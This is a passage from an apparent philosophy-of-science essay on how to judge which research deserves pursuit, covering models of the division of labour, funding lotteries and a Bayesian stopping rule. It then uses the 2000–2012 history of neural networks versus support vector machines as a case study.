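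Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that extreme initial beliefs can have the same effect, because stubborn scientists persist through a run of bad results. But a community that is both stubborn and poorly informed stays divided and never settles on the better option. His historical example is the bacterial theory of ulcers, with Palmer's 1954 study as the misleading result that everyone heard about. Radomski and colleagues found that researchers had already abandoned the theory by then, so the example is a poor illustration, though the model does not depend on it.

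A more serious difficulty is that limited communication helps only under certain conditions. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the settings of Zollman's model and found the benefit only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, small samples and options of nearly equal quality. In a trial of 100 patients, for example, the new treatment has less than a 2 per cent chance of curing fewer than half, so doctors would gain little from limiting communication. A real community can seldom tell how hard its problem is, so it cannot safely use the model to decide how much its members should communicate. Rosenstock and colleagues are more confident in the broader finding that temporary diversity helps, because it holds across different models.

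Later work gives another reason for diversity. In *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil consider circumstances in which the best option may change over time. If everyone takes the current best option, they are slow to notice the change, and fast communication makes it harder to keep anyone on the alternatives. However, Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps a community diverse can also delay its agreement on a successful theory.

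The scientists in Zollman's model always use the option they think best, so what they pursue follows from what they believe. Only ignorance or stubbornness can make them try different options from one another. The assumption that they use the option they think best is realistic for doctors, who should choose treatments for their patients that way. But researchers who can work on a theory without accepting it could share all their results and still divide the work.

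### Mavericks and followers

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, consider research that has no single answer. They represent a topic as a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square is an approach, and its height is the significance of what a scientist would learn by using that approach. The grid has two hills, but scientists know only the squares that they or others have visited. "Controls" ignore one another and go wherever the ground rises. "Followers" prefer neighbouring squares that someone has already explored, while "mavericks" avoid them.

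Ten controls found both summits in 95 of 100 simulations. Ten followers never did, and 200 followers did so only 12 per cent of the time. After 500 rounds, 400 controls had explored 24 per cent of the squares worth visiting, whereas 400 followers stopped at about 17 per cent because they got stuck on one another's trails. Mavericks did far better than either group, and adding some to a population of followers made the followers more productive.

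J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson disputed this case for mavericks in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015), arguing that deliberately seeking out new approaches need not be the best strategy. Weisberg and Muldoon also measure progress in a way that favours mavericks. They count the squares explored, and because research in their model requires no resources and every visit reveals the truth about a square, people who avoid explored squares will explore more of them in total. Real researchers may need new equipment and years of training to try an unfamiliar approach. Kitcher's argument is more secure because it requires only diminishing returns and a second approach that might succeed where the first fails.

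### Who should do the work

At the best split of 14 and 6, all 20 researchers can agree on every probability. Researchers working on the outsider can consistently accept the favourite's claims and rely on them elsewhere. In *Kuhn and the Question of Pursuit Worthiness*, Šešelja and Straßer distinguish a scientist's conviction that a theory is the best in its field from her convictions that it is the best one for her to work on and that it is worth pursuing. A researcher working on the outsider can believe that the favourite is the best theory in the field, that the outsider is the best one for her to work on, and that both are worth pursuing.

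Alexander Rueger worried in 1996 that if all scientists followed the same rules for choosing what to work on, they would all choose the same theory. Šešelja and colleagues answer him as they answer Kuhn, but the 20-researcher example supports a further reply. If all 20 follow the same rule, "Work where you would add most", 14 join one programme and 6 join the other, because the right choice changes as researchers join each programme.

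For the same reason, "someone should work on this" does not imply "you should". The first person to move to the outsider programme raises the community's chance of success by 1.5 percentage points, the sixth raises it by about 0.1, and a seventh would lower it slightly. The seventh person therefore has no reason to join, even though the programme is as likely to be right as it was before the others joined. Even when nobody is working on it, the model does not show which of the 20 people should move, because it treats them as interchangeable. In practice, that would depend on their skills and on what else each could do.

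It also does not follow that most of them should work on the outsider. With 11 people on it, the chance of at least one success is 82.0 per cent, which is higher than with none but lower than with six. So a programme can be both neglected and likely to fail.

The example also assumes that 20 people should work on this question. Kitcher notes that fields compete with one another for researchers, and that research competes with everything else a society wants. Even if a programme deserves more people than its rivals in the same field, another field may deserve them more.

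## Whether promise can be judged in advance, and when to stop

Signs of promise, expected gains and the best split of researchers all depend on estimates that someone has to make before the work begins. Paul Feyerabend thought it unreasonable to demand assurances at that stage. He called it "putting the cart before the horse" in a 1981 passage that Fischer quotes. His argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a theory deserves pursuit depends on how well it will perform.
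2. People can find out how well it will perform only by pursuing it.
3. So nobody can reasonably ask for a guarantee of performance before the pursuit starts.

According to Fischer, this seems to create a dilemma in which scientists have only hope as a reason to take up a new theory, and only the superstition that it isn't worth the effort as a reason to refuse.

The argument works against anyone who wants a guarantee, but few funders expect one. People can have evidence about how research will go before they see the result. *What Should We Do in Science?* gives the example of expensive experiments on fusion power. Nobody can predict whether fusion will be commercially useful, but physicists can expect the experiments to be good enough to settle the question. The second premise is therefore true only if "find out" means "find out for certain".

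Jamie Shaw developed a stronger version of Feyerabend's argument in 2022. People judge a new idea against the theories, methods and standards of evidence they already accept. Research can change any of these, and a successful programme may overturn the assumption that made it look hopeless. Shaw's example is Galileo, whose programme clashed with the accepted knowledge of his day. The right standard for judging it would have been the one that existed after the work, so it seems we can tell only in retrospect what was worth pursuing.

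More recently, the philosopher Derek Turner claimed, based on what people then knew about fossils, that nobody would ever know what colour dinosaurs were. Palaeontologists later discovered that some fossils preserve traces of melanosomes, the tiny structures that hold pigment, and began to work out colours from them.

Such cases prove that any standard can fail, but not that standards usually do. *What Should We Do in Science?* points out that the argument assumes fairly radical changes in future knowledge, and that nobody knows how radical those changes will be. Virmajoki (2023), in *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*, proposes assessing criteria of promise against a range of possible futures instead of a single prediction. This helps identify which criteria would fail badly if science changed. But a funder with one budget still has to decide how seriously to take each possible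 future, which is also a forecast, though a vaguer one.

Concluding that promise can be judged "only in retrospect" also confuses *ex ante* with *post hoc* pursuit-worthiness. We have to wait to learn whether a project succeeded, but we can judge whether it is a reasonable choice before we know the outcome.

### Research with and without a deadline

Shaw thinks people can sometimes judge promise in advance. According to Fischer, he defends an "equivalence principle", on which funders may treat all proposals as equally viable and the choice among them is a matter of taste, but only for what he calls luxury science. This is research without a practical or moral deadline, such as experimental tests of Hawking radiation, the faint glow that black holes should give off. Urgent science, such as developing a vaccine during a pandemic, has to deliver by a certain date, and he thinks people can rank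 proposals for it. Some supporters of AI alignment research claim the same urgency for their work. In a companion paper, Shaw argues that the terms "basic" and "applied" make sense only within urgent science.

His evidence comes from predictive validity studies, which test how well reviewers' scores for manuscripts or grant proposals correlate with later measures of success, such as citations or uptake in policy. Shaw concludes that reviewers can predict success to some degree over periods of less than five years, but not over longer ones. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV*, a blog post on research funding, is more favourable to reviewers. It says they predict later impact substantially better than chance, especially for the most influential papers, though much of the variation remains unexplained.

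Reviewers can be wrong most of the time and still be worth consulting. Suppose 100 proposals compete for 20 grants, and 10 of the proposals would succeed if funded. Picking at random would fund two of those ten on average. If reviewers give each of the ten a 40 per cent chance of winning a grant, they would fund four on average. They would miss six good proposals, and 16 of their 20 grants would fail, but they would still fund twice as many successful proposals as random selection. Defending the equivalence principle therefore requires evidence that reviewers have no useful foresight, which is much harder to establish than that they have little.

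Studies of peer review are poorly suited to establishing whether reviewers can judge promise in advance. Most rejected proposals never become projects, so researchers mainly compare proposals that reviewers already liked. Reviewers may be unable to tell the very good from the fairly good among these proposals but still be able to exclude hopeless ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of a project's success, because people cite work for many reasons and a grant itself helps to produce papers that others can cite. Many other studies measure only whether reviewers agree, and reviewers can agree and all be wrong.

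Fischer replies that basic research has deadlines too. Shaw grants that basic researchers want results soon, but only for promotion and prestige. Fischer answers that if a project offers neither for long enough, researchers will stop joining it, and whatever they would have discovered may be lost for good. In particle physics, for example, some worry that without a successor to the Large Hadron Collider, young physicists will have no large experiment to train on. The field could then lose skills it would need for any later machine.

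He is right about the deadlines, and they do mean that physicists need a way to rank proposals, but they don't show that physicists have one. Shaw's evidence is about how far ahead reviewers can foresee results. A collider that will produce results in thirty years is well beyond that limit, whether or not the field can wait.

Another of Fischer's points weakens Shaw's distinction more. He thinks success is easier to predict when research answers a clearly stated need, because people can then divide the work into steps and evaluate each one. Basic research more often changes direction after an unexpected result. If predictability depends on being able to divide the work into such steps, a basic project with a precise question may be easier to assess than an urgent one with a vague aim.

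Taken literally, the equivalence principle would also rank a new test of whether the earth is flat equal to a search for dark matter. Molinari (2026) argues that the principle is absurd as advice, and offers three conditions that together make a pursuit worthless: few people work on it, its goals hardly overlap with those of other scientific communities, and it has little prospect of achieving anything outside its own field. The first condition alone would rule out almost every new programme, including the bacterial theory of ulcers in 1980. That theory did not meet the second, because many doctors wanted to know what caused ulcers. Judging the third, however, again requires some foresight.

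### Funding by lottery

A funder who doubts the reviewers' foresight can use a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weakest proposals, and sometimes fund a few of the best outright, before a random draw decides among the rest. If the equivalence principle held, nobody could identify the weakest proposals, so the funder would only check eligibility and then draw from all eligible applicants.

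The best-known argument for including some chance comes from a simulation. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* adds a funder to Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape, where each square is an approach and higher squares are more significant. Scientists hold grants for two to seven years, then compete for new ones with newcomers, who start on random squares. About one applicant in five succeeds. Under peer review, the funder chooses the applicants on the highest squares it knows about. It knows the heights only within two squares of past or present projects, and rejects everyone beyond that. Under a lottery, the funder chooses applicants at random, regardless of height.

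Avin based the short range of vision partly on a 2016 study by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, which measured a research proposal's novelty by the share of its key terms that did not appear in earlier literature. Proposals got the best scores when about half their key terms were new, and scores fell steeply when more than 70 per cent were.

On landscapes of 10,000 squares or more, the lottery produced much more significant knowledge over 50 simulated years than peer review. In some runs, Avin let discoveries change the landscape. A finished project left nothing more to learn on its square, and a major discovery lowered the squares around it and raised a new hill somewhere else. In these runs, the lottery did about as well on large landscapes as an imaginary funder who knew every height. A mixed scheme gave half the money to the best visible proposals and half by lot to applicants beyond the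 funder's view. It still outperformed peer review when the funder could see four or five squares, although the case for a pure lottery was weaker by that point.

These results depend heavily on where the newcomers start. The model scatters them at random, which Avin admits is probably unrealistic, so a draw among them samples the whole landscape. Real applicants tend to propose work close to what they trained in, so a draw among them would explore much less. The model also assumes that all scientists are equally able and every project succeeds, which leaves reviewers no weak applicants to screen out. It treats reviewers as completely blind to unfamiliar work, though real reviewers are usually just less certain about it. Avin warns against basing policy directly on a single idealised model.

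Some funders have tried lotteries anyway. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (2018) compares three partly random grant schemes that aim to encourage novel ideas. The Health Research Council of New Zealand's Explorer Grants began in 2013, while the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" grants and New Zealand's "Seed Projects" changed their methods in 2017. These schemes show that a lottery is workable, but not that it funds better research. LSE's *Blind luck* (2019) called for a joint effort to compare the outcomes of lotteries and ordinary peer review, and cited simulations as the evidence that lotteries might do better.

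If reviewers' foresight fails after about five years, a funder who began drawing lots in 2017 could not have learned before 2022 whether the lottery did better over the longer period. A lottery can also provide the evidence that predictive validity studies lack. If reviewers scored every proposal and the funder then awarded part of the money at random, ignoring the scores, some low-scoring projects would go ahead, and researchers could see whether they did worse.

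There are alternatives to central peer review besides lotteries. *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding* compares lotteries with schemes that give researchers a basic sum without a competition, and Bedessem (2019) suggests decentralising the evaluation of projects.

### Criticism and continuing review

People who cannot rank proposals may still be able to find fault with some of them. In *Sins of inquiry*, DiMarco and Khalifa (2022) treat pursuits as ways of asking and answering questions, and hold that scientists are open to criticism when they break the norms for doing so. They call these norms "apokritic", from the Greek for giving an answer. Fischer describes two kinds of apokritic norm, obligations and prohibitions. Under an obligation, some scientists with the right capability should pursue any question that has a certain feature. For example, if virologists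 could develop a vaccine during a pandemic and none of them tried, they would deserve criticism. Under a prohibition, nobody should pursue a question that has a certain fault, such as requiring an experiment that would make animals suffer unnecessarily.

This approach avoids much of Feyerabend's argument, because a critic can often spot a fault without predicting whether the research will succeed. For example, she may notice that someone has already done the study or that the proposed method cannot answer the question.

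But most proposals have no disqualifying fault, and a funder cannot pay for them all. Fischer adds that a general duty to help fight a pandemic does not determine which theory a scientist should work on, while more specific norms may conflict, as when the only way to develop a vaccine harms animals. DiMarco and Khalifa allow stronger reasons to override any norm. The funder then has to decide which reasons are stronger, which again means weighing benefits against costs.

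Penn and Bauer (2025), in *Judging the Worth of Pursuing*, would replace the single verdict with "dynamic trajectories of support", so that a project's share of resources changes as the project does. They judge a project by how it responds to experiments and observations, to other models that researchers are developing at the same time, and to changes in how people use its results. They illustrate the first kind of response by comparing Ptolemaic astronomy with pseudoscientific versions of geocentrism. Their other cases come from epidemiologists' risk assessments and climate modelling. In their view, philosophers of science who also know the particular science should work inside projects and make these judgments as the research goes on.

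Reviewing a project every year takes less foresight than judging it once, because the funder has to decide only whether the next year's work is worth paying for. But a project can adjust to every new result and still make no progress. Ptolemaic astronomers adjusted their models to observations for centuries without resolving the problem Copernicus complained about. A funder therefore also needs to know how much disappointment justifies ending support.

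### A stopping rule

Lakatos allowed researchers to stay with a degenerating programme because it might recover. Feyerabend objected that if it is reasonable to wait, it is just as reasonable to wait a little longer, so no one following Lakatos's standards would ever have to stop. This is a fair criticism of a standard without a time limit, but it has much less force if researchers decide in advance how much each failure should count.

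Suppose a programme has a 10 per cent chance of being sound, meaning that it would succeed if researchers saw it through. Before starting, they agree with the funder on a milestone. A sound programme would reach it within three years with probability 0.8, and an unsound one with probability 0.2. By Bayes's theorem, the chance that the programme is sound becomes

P(sound | miss) = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.02/0.74 ≈ 2.7 per cent

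if the programme misses the milestone, and

P(sound | hit) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08/0.26 ≈ 31 per cent

if it reaches it. In the earlier comparison of gains and costs, the long shot was better than its safer rival as long as its chance of success was above 4.5 per cent. By that standard, researchers should continue after a hit and stop after a miss.

The rule stops some sound programmes and lets some unsound ones continue. Out of 100 such programmes, 10 are sound and 90 are not. On average, 26 reach the milestone, but only 8 of these are sound. Stopping the 74 that miss it ends 2 sound programmes and 72 unsound ones. To keep those 2 sound programmes, a funder would have to continue funding all 74.

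The break-even point also falls as researchers spend money, because stopping cannot recover it. The long shot cost 4 units in all. If researchers have spent 2 of them by the milestone, and the other figures stay the same, the programmes are equal when 100 × p + 2.5 − 2 = 3, which gives p = 2.5 per cent. A programme at 2.7 per cent should then continue. If they have spent only 1 unit, the break-even point is 3.5 per cent and the programme should stop. A milestone is therefore most useful early, when stopping saves more money.

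People who start with different opinions can use the same rule, because each miss divides everyone's odds that the programme is sound by four.

| Chance at the start | After one miss | After two misses | After three misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 5.9% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 5.9% | 1.5% |

With the break-even point at 4.5 per cent, a supporter who began at 20 per cent has reason to try for a second milestone, and one who began at 50 per cent has reason to try for a third. Neither can justify continuing after missing that milestone. So waiting is sometimes reasonable, but each miss weakens the case for waiting longer. This assumes that the misses are independent evidence. If one faulty instrument caused all three, they should count for little more than one miss.

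Researchers have to fix the milestone beforehand because they can nearly always find something to call progress afterwards. Suppose they may choose it in hindsight, and can then claim a success with probability 0.95 if the programme is sound and 0.7 if it is unsound. A claimed success then raises the chance that the programme is sound from 10 per cent to only about 13 per cent (0.095/0.725). Critics can also misuse hindsight by dismissing a result as trivial once someone has achieved it. It helps to write down the date, the resources the programme will have, what counts as reaching the milestone, who will decide, and what will happen if the programme misses it.

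The milestone must also be one that sound programmes reach much more often than unsound ones. Publishing ten papers would be a poor choice if both kinds did it equally often, because reaching or missing that target would not change the odds that a programme is sound.

The rule can give the wrong result when progress depends on a tool the programme does not control, such as a telescope that others are building. Suppose nobody can reach the milestone without the tool, and there is a 25 per cent chance that it will arrive in time. A sound programme then has only a 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 chance of reaching the milestone, and an unsound one a 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 chance. A miss should lower the chance that the programme is sound from 10 per cent to about 8.6 per cent (0.08/0.935), still well above 4.5 per cent. Researchers who use the original probabilities will calculate 2.7 per cent and wrongly stop.

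They will do better to ask first whether the tool arrived. If it did, the miss counts fully against the programme; otherwise it is no evidence of whether the programme is sound, and the chance stays at 10 per cent. The three years should therefore run from the day the tool becomes available.

Feyerabend's objection then applies again, because supporters can blame a missing tool indefinitely. They should have to name the tool in advance and say what the programme could do with it that it cannot do now. Even then, the programme may not be worth its full budget while it waits for the tool, although it is as likely to be sound as before. If the researchers can do little in the meantime, the funder can pay a few of them to maintain the necessary skills and spend the rest of the money elsewhere.

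## What was known about neural networks from 2000 to 2012

Researchers built simple neural networks in the late 1950s but lost interest when a single layer of units proved too limited. They returned to them after 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a method called backpropagation. Others had found the basic idea earlier, but the 1986 paper made it popular. Backpropagation compares a network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how to change each connection to reduce the error. A computer adjusts every connection slightly and repeats this for a very large number of examples.

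Much of the evidence from this period comes from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Researchers train a program on 60,000 of them and test it on the other 10,000, so each misread digit adds 0.01 percentage points to the error rate. Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, cites an estimate that people misread about 0.2 per cent of the digits, though nobody had measured this on the whole test set.

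### Cheques and support vector machines

In the 1990s, the best-known neural networks for reading digits came from Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs. These were convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. Such a network has fewer connections to adjust and can recognise a stroke wherever it appears. LeNet-5, which the group described in 1998, misread 0.95 per cent of the MNIST test digits. Adding shifted, stretched and slanted copies of the training images reduced the error rate to 0.8 per cent.

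By then the technology was in commercial use. According to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, NCR built it into its cheque-reading machines in 1996. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes the journalist Cade Metz's claim that LeCun's system at one point read more than 10 per cent of all cheques deposited in the United States.

The main rival to neural networks was the support vector machine, which sorts examples into two classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, usually after a mathematical transformation that makes the classes easier to separate. Many researchers preferred it because its mathematics was elegant and training always found the best boundary by the method's own standard, while training a neural network could produce a poor solution.

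Burges and Schölkopf reported in 1996 that they had cut a support vector machine's error rate on handwritten digits from 1.4 to 1.0 per cent by building in the knowledge that a digit stays the same when it moves slightly. By 1998 Schölkopf had reached 0.8 per cent, the same as the neural network LeNet-5. LeNet-5 needed about 400,000 multiplications and additions to read one digit, compared with about 14 million for an ordinary support vector machine, although a streamlined support vector machine came close to LeNet-5's figure. But an ordinary support vector machine did well without any information about which pixels were next to each other, so it could be used on problems unrelated to images.

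Neural networks nevertheless went out of fashion. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt's *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003) said that they had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had "fallen out of favor" over the previous five years. It also reported a remark by the organisers of the 2000 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), a leading machine-learning meeting, that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted and papers that mentioned support vector machines were more likely to be accepted. This is good evidence that neural networks were out of fashion, but it does not show that reviewers rejected papers because of the term, since the papers may also have been weaker.

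Simard and colleagues blamed the decline on a belief that training a network required "arcane black magic". Another reason, according to Understanding AI, is that LeCun and others had poor results when they tried neural networks on larger and more complex images.

Neural networks did not decline everywhere. *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) used a database of scientific publications to compare them with symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. By its measure, neural networks had clearly overtaken symbolic AI by the mid-1990s. But its search terms would also have picked up engineers who only used neural networks as a tool, and the comparison left out support vector machines. The finding is therefore consistent with few researchers at the leading conferences trying to improve neural networks.

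### Better results on digits, 2002 to 2006

In 2002 DeCoste and Schölkopf published the best results yet for support vector machines on MNIST. They first trained a machine and picked out its support vectors, the training examples that determine where the boundary lies. They then made shifted copies of these examples and trained a second machine on the enlarged set. One version had an error rate of 0.68 per cent. Another, which used straightened digits and 13 copies of each support vector, reached 0.56 per cent.

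The following year, Simard and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 0.4 per cent with a convolutional network. They introduced "elastic" distortions, which push neighbouring pixels in similar random directions to imitate small, uncontrolled movements of the hand. They tested several combinations of network and distortion, which shows what each change contributed. A convolutional network trained with simpler distortions, such as rotation and slanting, had an error rate of 0.6 per cent, about the same as DeCoste and Schölkopf's machines. Elastic distortions lowered this to 0.4 per cent. The error rate of an ordinary network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, fell from 1.6 per cent with no distortions to 0.7 per cent with elastic ones.

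Keysers examined which digits the leading systems got wrong. He repeatedly drew random samples from the test digits and estimated a 96 per cent probability that the Microsoft network was really better than DeCoste and Schölkopf's support vector machine, which had an error rate of 0.56 per cent. But he thought the learning method mattered less than how well each system coped with variations in handwriting. He saw only a slight advantage for neural networks, which could train on newly distorted images in every round. His table also includes a support vector machine from Hitachi that used special preprocessing and had an error rate of 0.42 per cent, the same as the Microsoft network's before rounding.

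He also warned that MNIST had no separate set of images for adjusting a system's settings. Some researchers may have tried many settings on the test digits and reported the best, which would make their error rates look too low. The Microsoft team had avoided this by setting aside 10,000 of the training images.

### The CIFAR programme

Hinton was a fellow of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) from 1987 to 1998. In 2004 he, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed a new CIFAR programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, quotes the proposal's aims, which were to understand how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build computer systems that learn in similar ways. LeCun was an early member. In 2005 the programme held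 a week-long summer school in Toronto for 28 participants.

Sandusky, writing for CIFAR just after the prize, describes the earlier period as one of "widespread skepticism" and occasional shortages of money. This may well be accurate, but CIFAR has an interest in presenting its support as farsighted. *Curriculum Vitae* (Hinton, 2015) lists several honours from the same years, including a fellowship of the Royal Society in 1998 and an award for research excellence from the main international AI conference in 2005. Hinton was an eminent scientist with a permanent post, whatever his colleagues thought of neural networks.

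### Layer-by-layer pretraining

Most neural networks of the time had only one hidden layer, meaning a layer between the input and the output. Researchers had found it hard to train networks with more than two or three. In backpropagation, the signal used to adjust each connection usually shrinks as it passes back through the layers. If each layer passed on a quarter of the signal, only about a thousandth would remain after five layers, and the early layers would hardly learn. Convolutional networks were an exception, because their connections share the same few adjustable values.

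*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) described a way to train a deep network one layer at a time. The first layer learns to model images of digits by finding features, such as strokes, that tend to occur in them. It needs no labels for which digit each image shows. Its output becomes the data for the second layer, which finds patterns among those features, and so on up the network. A slower procedure then adjusts all the layers together, which is easier because the connections start from useful values instead of random ones.

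*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* reported that the resulting network had an error rate of 1.25 per cent on MNIST. This is not comparable with the 0.4 per cent of 2003, because the 2006 network was trained without distorted images or information about which pixels were neighbours. Under those conditions, ordinary networks had error rates of about 1.5 or 1.6 per cent, and support vector machines between 1.1 and 1.4 per cent. So pretraining brought general-purpose neural networks roughly level with support vector machines.

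Pretraining made little difference where researchers already had a good convolutional network and plenty of distorted images. In 2006 Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and others used pretraining in a convolutional network and reached an error rate of 0.39 per cent. Their network misclassified only about three fewer digits than the Microsoft network.

Pretraining revived interest mainly because it seemed to solve the problem of training deep networks, which had held the programme back for years. It also allowed networks to learn from unlabelled images, which are much easier to collect than labelled ones. Bengio and LeCun argued in 2007 that hard tasks would need deep networks. But by then researchers had tested pretraining mostly on fairly simple problems such as recognising digits, where many other methods already worked well.

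In the same year, supporters held an unofficial meeting on deep learning beside the NIPS conference. Hinton also gave a tutorial on pretraining, *Deep Belief Nets* (2007), in the official programme. Outside this circle, opinion changed slowly. In Understanding AI's article, the writer recalls that a course on AI he took at Princeton in 2008 gave him the impression that neural networks had become a backwater. He wrote this long after neural networks had succeeded, and one course is a small sample, but his impression fits what Simard and colleagues had written in 2003.

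### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

Graphics cards, developed for video games, perform many simple calculations at once. Training a neural network consists largely of such calculations. Until 2007, programmers had to write them as drawing operations to run them on a card. Some did so, including Steinkraus, a member of the 2003 Microsoft team, but the gains in speed were modest. That year Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write code for its cards in a language similar to C.

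Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used CUDA to test whether pretraining and other complications were necessary. They trained five ordinary networks, with between two and nine hidden layers, by plain backpropagation, and distorted all the training images afresh in every round. The best network had five hidden layers and about 12 million connections, and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits (0.35 per cent). Training it took nearly five days on a graphics card that ran backpropagation 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, which would have taken about six months.

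This was a record, but by only four digits, and Keysers had found that even a seven-digit difference between two systems fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It is more informative to compare the result with that of the Microsoft team's ordinary network of 2003, because both groups used fully connected networks and elastic distortions. The error rate had halved, from 0.7 to 0.35 per cent, with larger and deeper networks and far more computing. The network with nine hidden layers did worse (0.44 per cent) than the one with five, but the experiment showed that people could train deep networks without pretraining if they had enough computing power and varied examples.

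The main MNIST results can be grouped by what the researchers gave each system to work with.

| Conditions | Neural networks | Support vector machines |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, no information about neighbouring pixels | 1.6% (2003); 1.25% with pretraining (2006) | 1.4% (1996); 1.1% with a slightly different technique |
| Simple distortions or shifts | 0.8% (LeNet-5, 1998); 0.6% (2003) | 0.8% (1998); 0.68%, or 0.56% with straightened digits (2002) |
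| Elastic distortions | 0.4% (convolutional, 2003); 0.35% (ordinary, 2010) | No result in Simard's or Keysers's tables |

The methods have similar error rates within each of the first two rows, though the comparison in the second row is approximate because the groups used different distortions. The third row has the lowest error rates but no entry for support vector machines, so these rates cannot show how much of the advantage came from neural networks and how much from the distortions.

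Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, lowered the record error rate on MNIST to 0.31 per cent by combining several networks. They noted that no one else had improved the record substantially for seven years. The group then turned to convolutional networks on graphics cards. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the work, a combination of these networks won a traffic-sign contest in 2011, doing better than people, and another later reached about 0.2 per cent on MNIST.

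### Speech and photographs, 2009 to 2012

Speech recognition was the first large commercial problem on which the new deep networks did well. The first paper in Hinton's list of publications to apply deep belief networks to speech is a 2009 workshop paper on recognising phones, the individual sounds of speech. By 2012 the list includes articles on the subject in two signal-processing journals. According to Metz, quoted in Communications of the ACM, Hinton began a project at Microsoft in 2009, and within months he and two graduate students had matched a system that the company had been developing for more than ten years. Another of his students took the method to Google, which soon used it in Android smartphones. The quoted passage gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell how close the match was, but Google's decision to use the method is evidence that it worked outside the laboratory.

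Hinton's group trained its 2009 speech network on Nvidia cards. Hinton later recalled that he told a thousand machine-learning researchers at a conference to buy the cards, and that Nvidia then refused his request for a free one.

Photographs were harder to classify than digits because they vary much more and can show thousands of kinds of object. In 2007, Fei-Fei Li began a project at Princeton to collect labelled images on a larger scale than before. Her team first published the collection, ImageNet, in 2009, and it eventually grew to 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. Li recalls that a mentor told her she had taken the idea too far, and that most colleagues did not think more data would help. From 2010 she ran an annual contest on a smaller version with 1,000 categories. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 result.

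In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest. The contest counted an answer as correct if the right category was among a program's five best guesses. Understanding AI reports that AlexNet was 85 per cent accurate by this measure, 10 percentage points above the 2011 winner, so the error rate fell from about 25 to 15 per cent. A computer-vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed in 2018 remembered error rates of about 27 per cent for each of the three best rivals and 17 per cent for Hinton's team. Both accounts give a gap of about ten points, far larger than any difference between the leading systems on MNIST.

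AlexNet was designed much like LeCun's networks from the 1990s. It had eight layers instead of seven, but 60 million adjustable values instead of 60,000. Its builders trained it on two graphics cards with over a million labelled photographs. LeCun had neither the hardware nor the images to do this in the 1990s. Li had not expected a neural network to win, and wrote that most people in her field thought of the method as "a dusty artifact".

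No one choosing what to research before 2012 could have relied on that year's result. Here is what an informed observer could have known at four earlier dates.

| Date | Results in favour of neural networks | Reasons for doubt | Computing and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Banks used them to read cheques; LeNet-5 was as accurate on digits as the best support vector machines and cheaper to run | Poor results on larger images; a reputation for being hard to train; falling interest at NIPS | LeNet-5 took two or three days to train on 60,000 digits |
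| 2005 | A convolutional network had reached 0.4% on MNIST, against 0.56% for DeCoste and Schölkopf's machine | Much of the gain came from elastic distortions; networks with many layers were still hard to train | Processors were about 30 times faster than in the mid-1990s; the first networks ran on graphics cards, with modest gains |
| 2007 | Pretraining made it possible to train deeper networks, and brought general-purpose ones level with support vector machines | Most tests were on simple problems; a support vector machine had also reached 0.42% on MNIST | CUDA made graphics cards much easier to program |
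| 2010 | Plain backpropagation had set a record of 0.35% on MNIST; the first speech results were promising | The MNIST record was narrow; a support vector machine won the first ImageNet contest | Graphics cards trained networks 40 times faster than ordinary processors; the ImageNet contest offered over a million labelled photographs |

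## Whether the evidence of the time justified work on neural networks

In 2007 nobody could point to AlexNet, or to a phone that used deep networks to recognise speech. A supporter of neural networks who wanted colleagues to join in, or a funder to pay, had to argue from what people already knew. The best argument available went roughly like this:

1. The work was cheap.
2. Success would be worth a great deal.
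3. Neural networks had already succeeded at some tasks, so their chance of further success was more than negligible.
4. Researchers knew what to try next.
5. The rival methods had a limit that someone had identified.
6. Few people were working on the problem.

Therefore, some researchers had good reason to work on neural networks.

A person could agree with all six premises and still think support vector machines were the better method. But sceptics had a reasonable reply to each premise, and some premises were weaker in 2005 than in 2007.

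### Costs, payoffs and next steps

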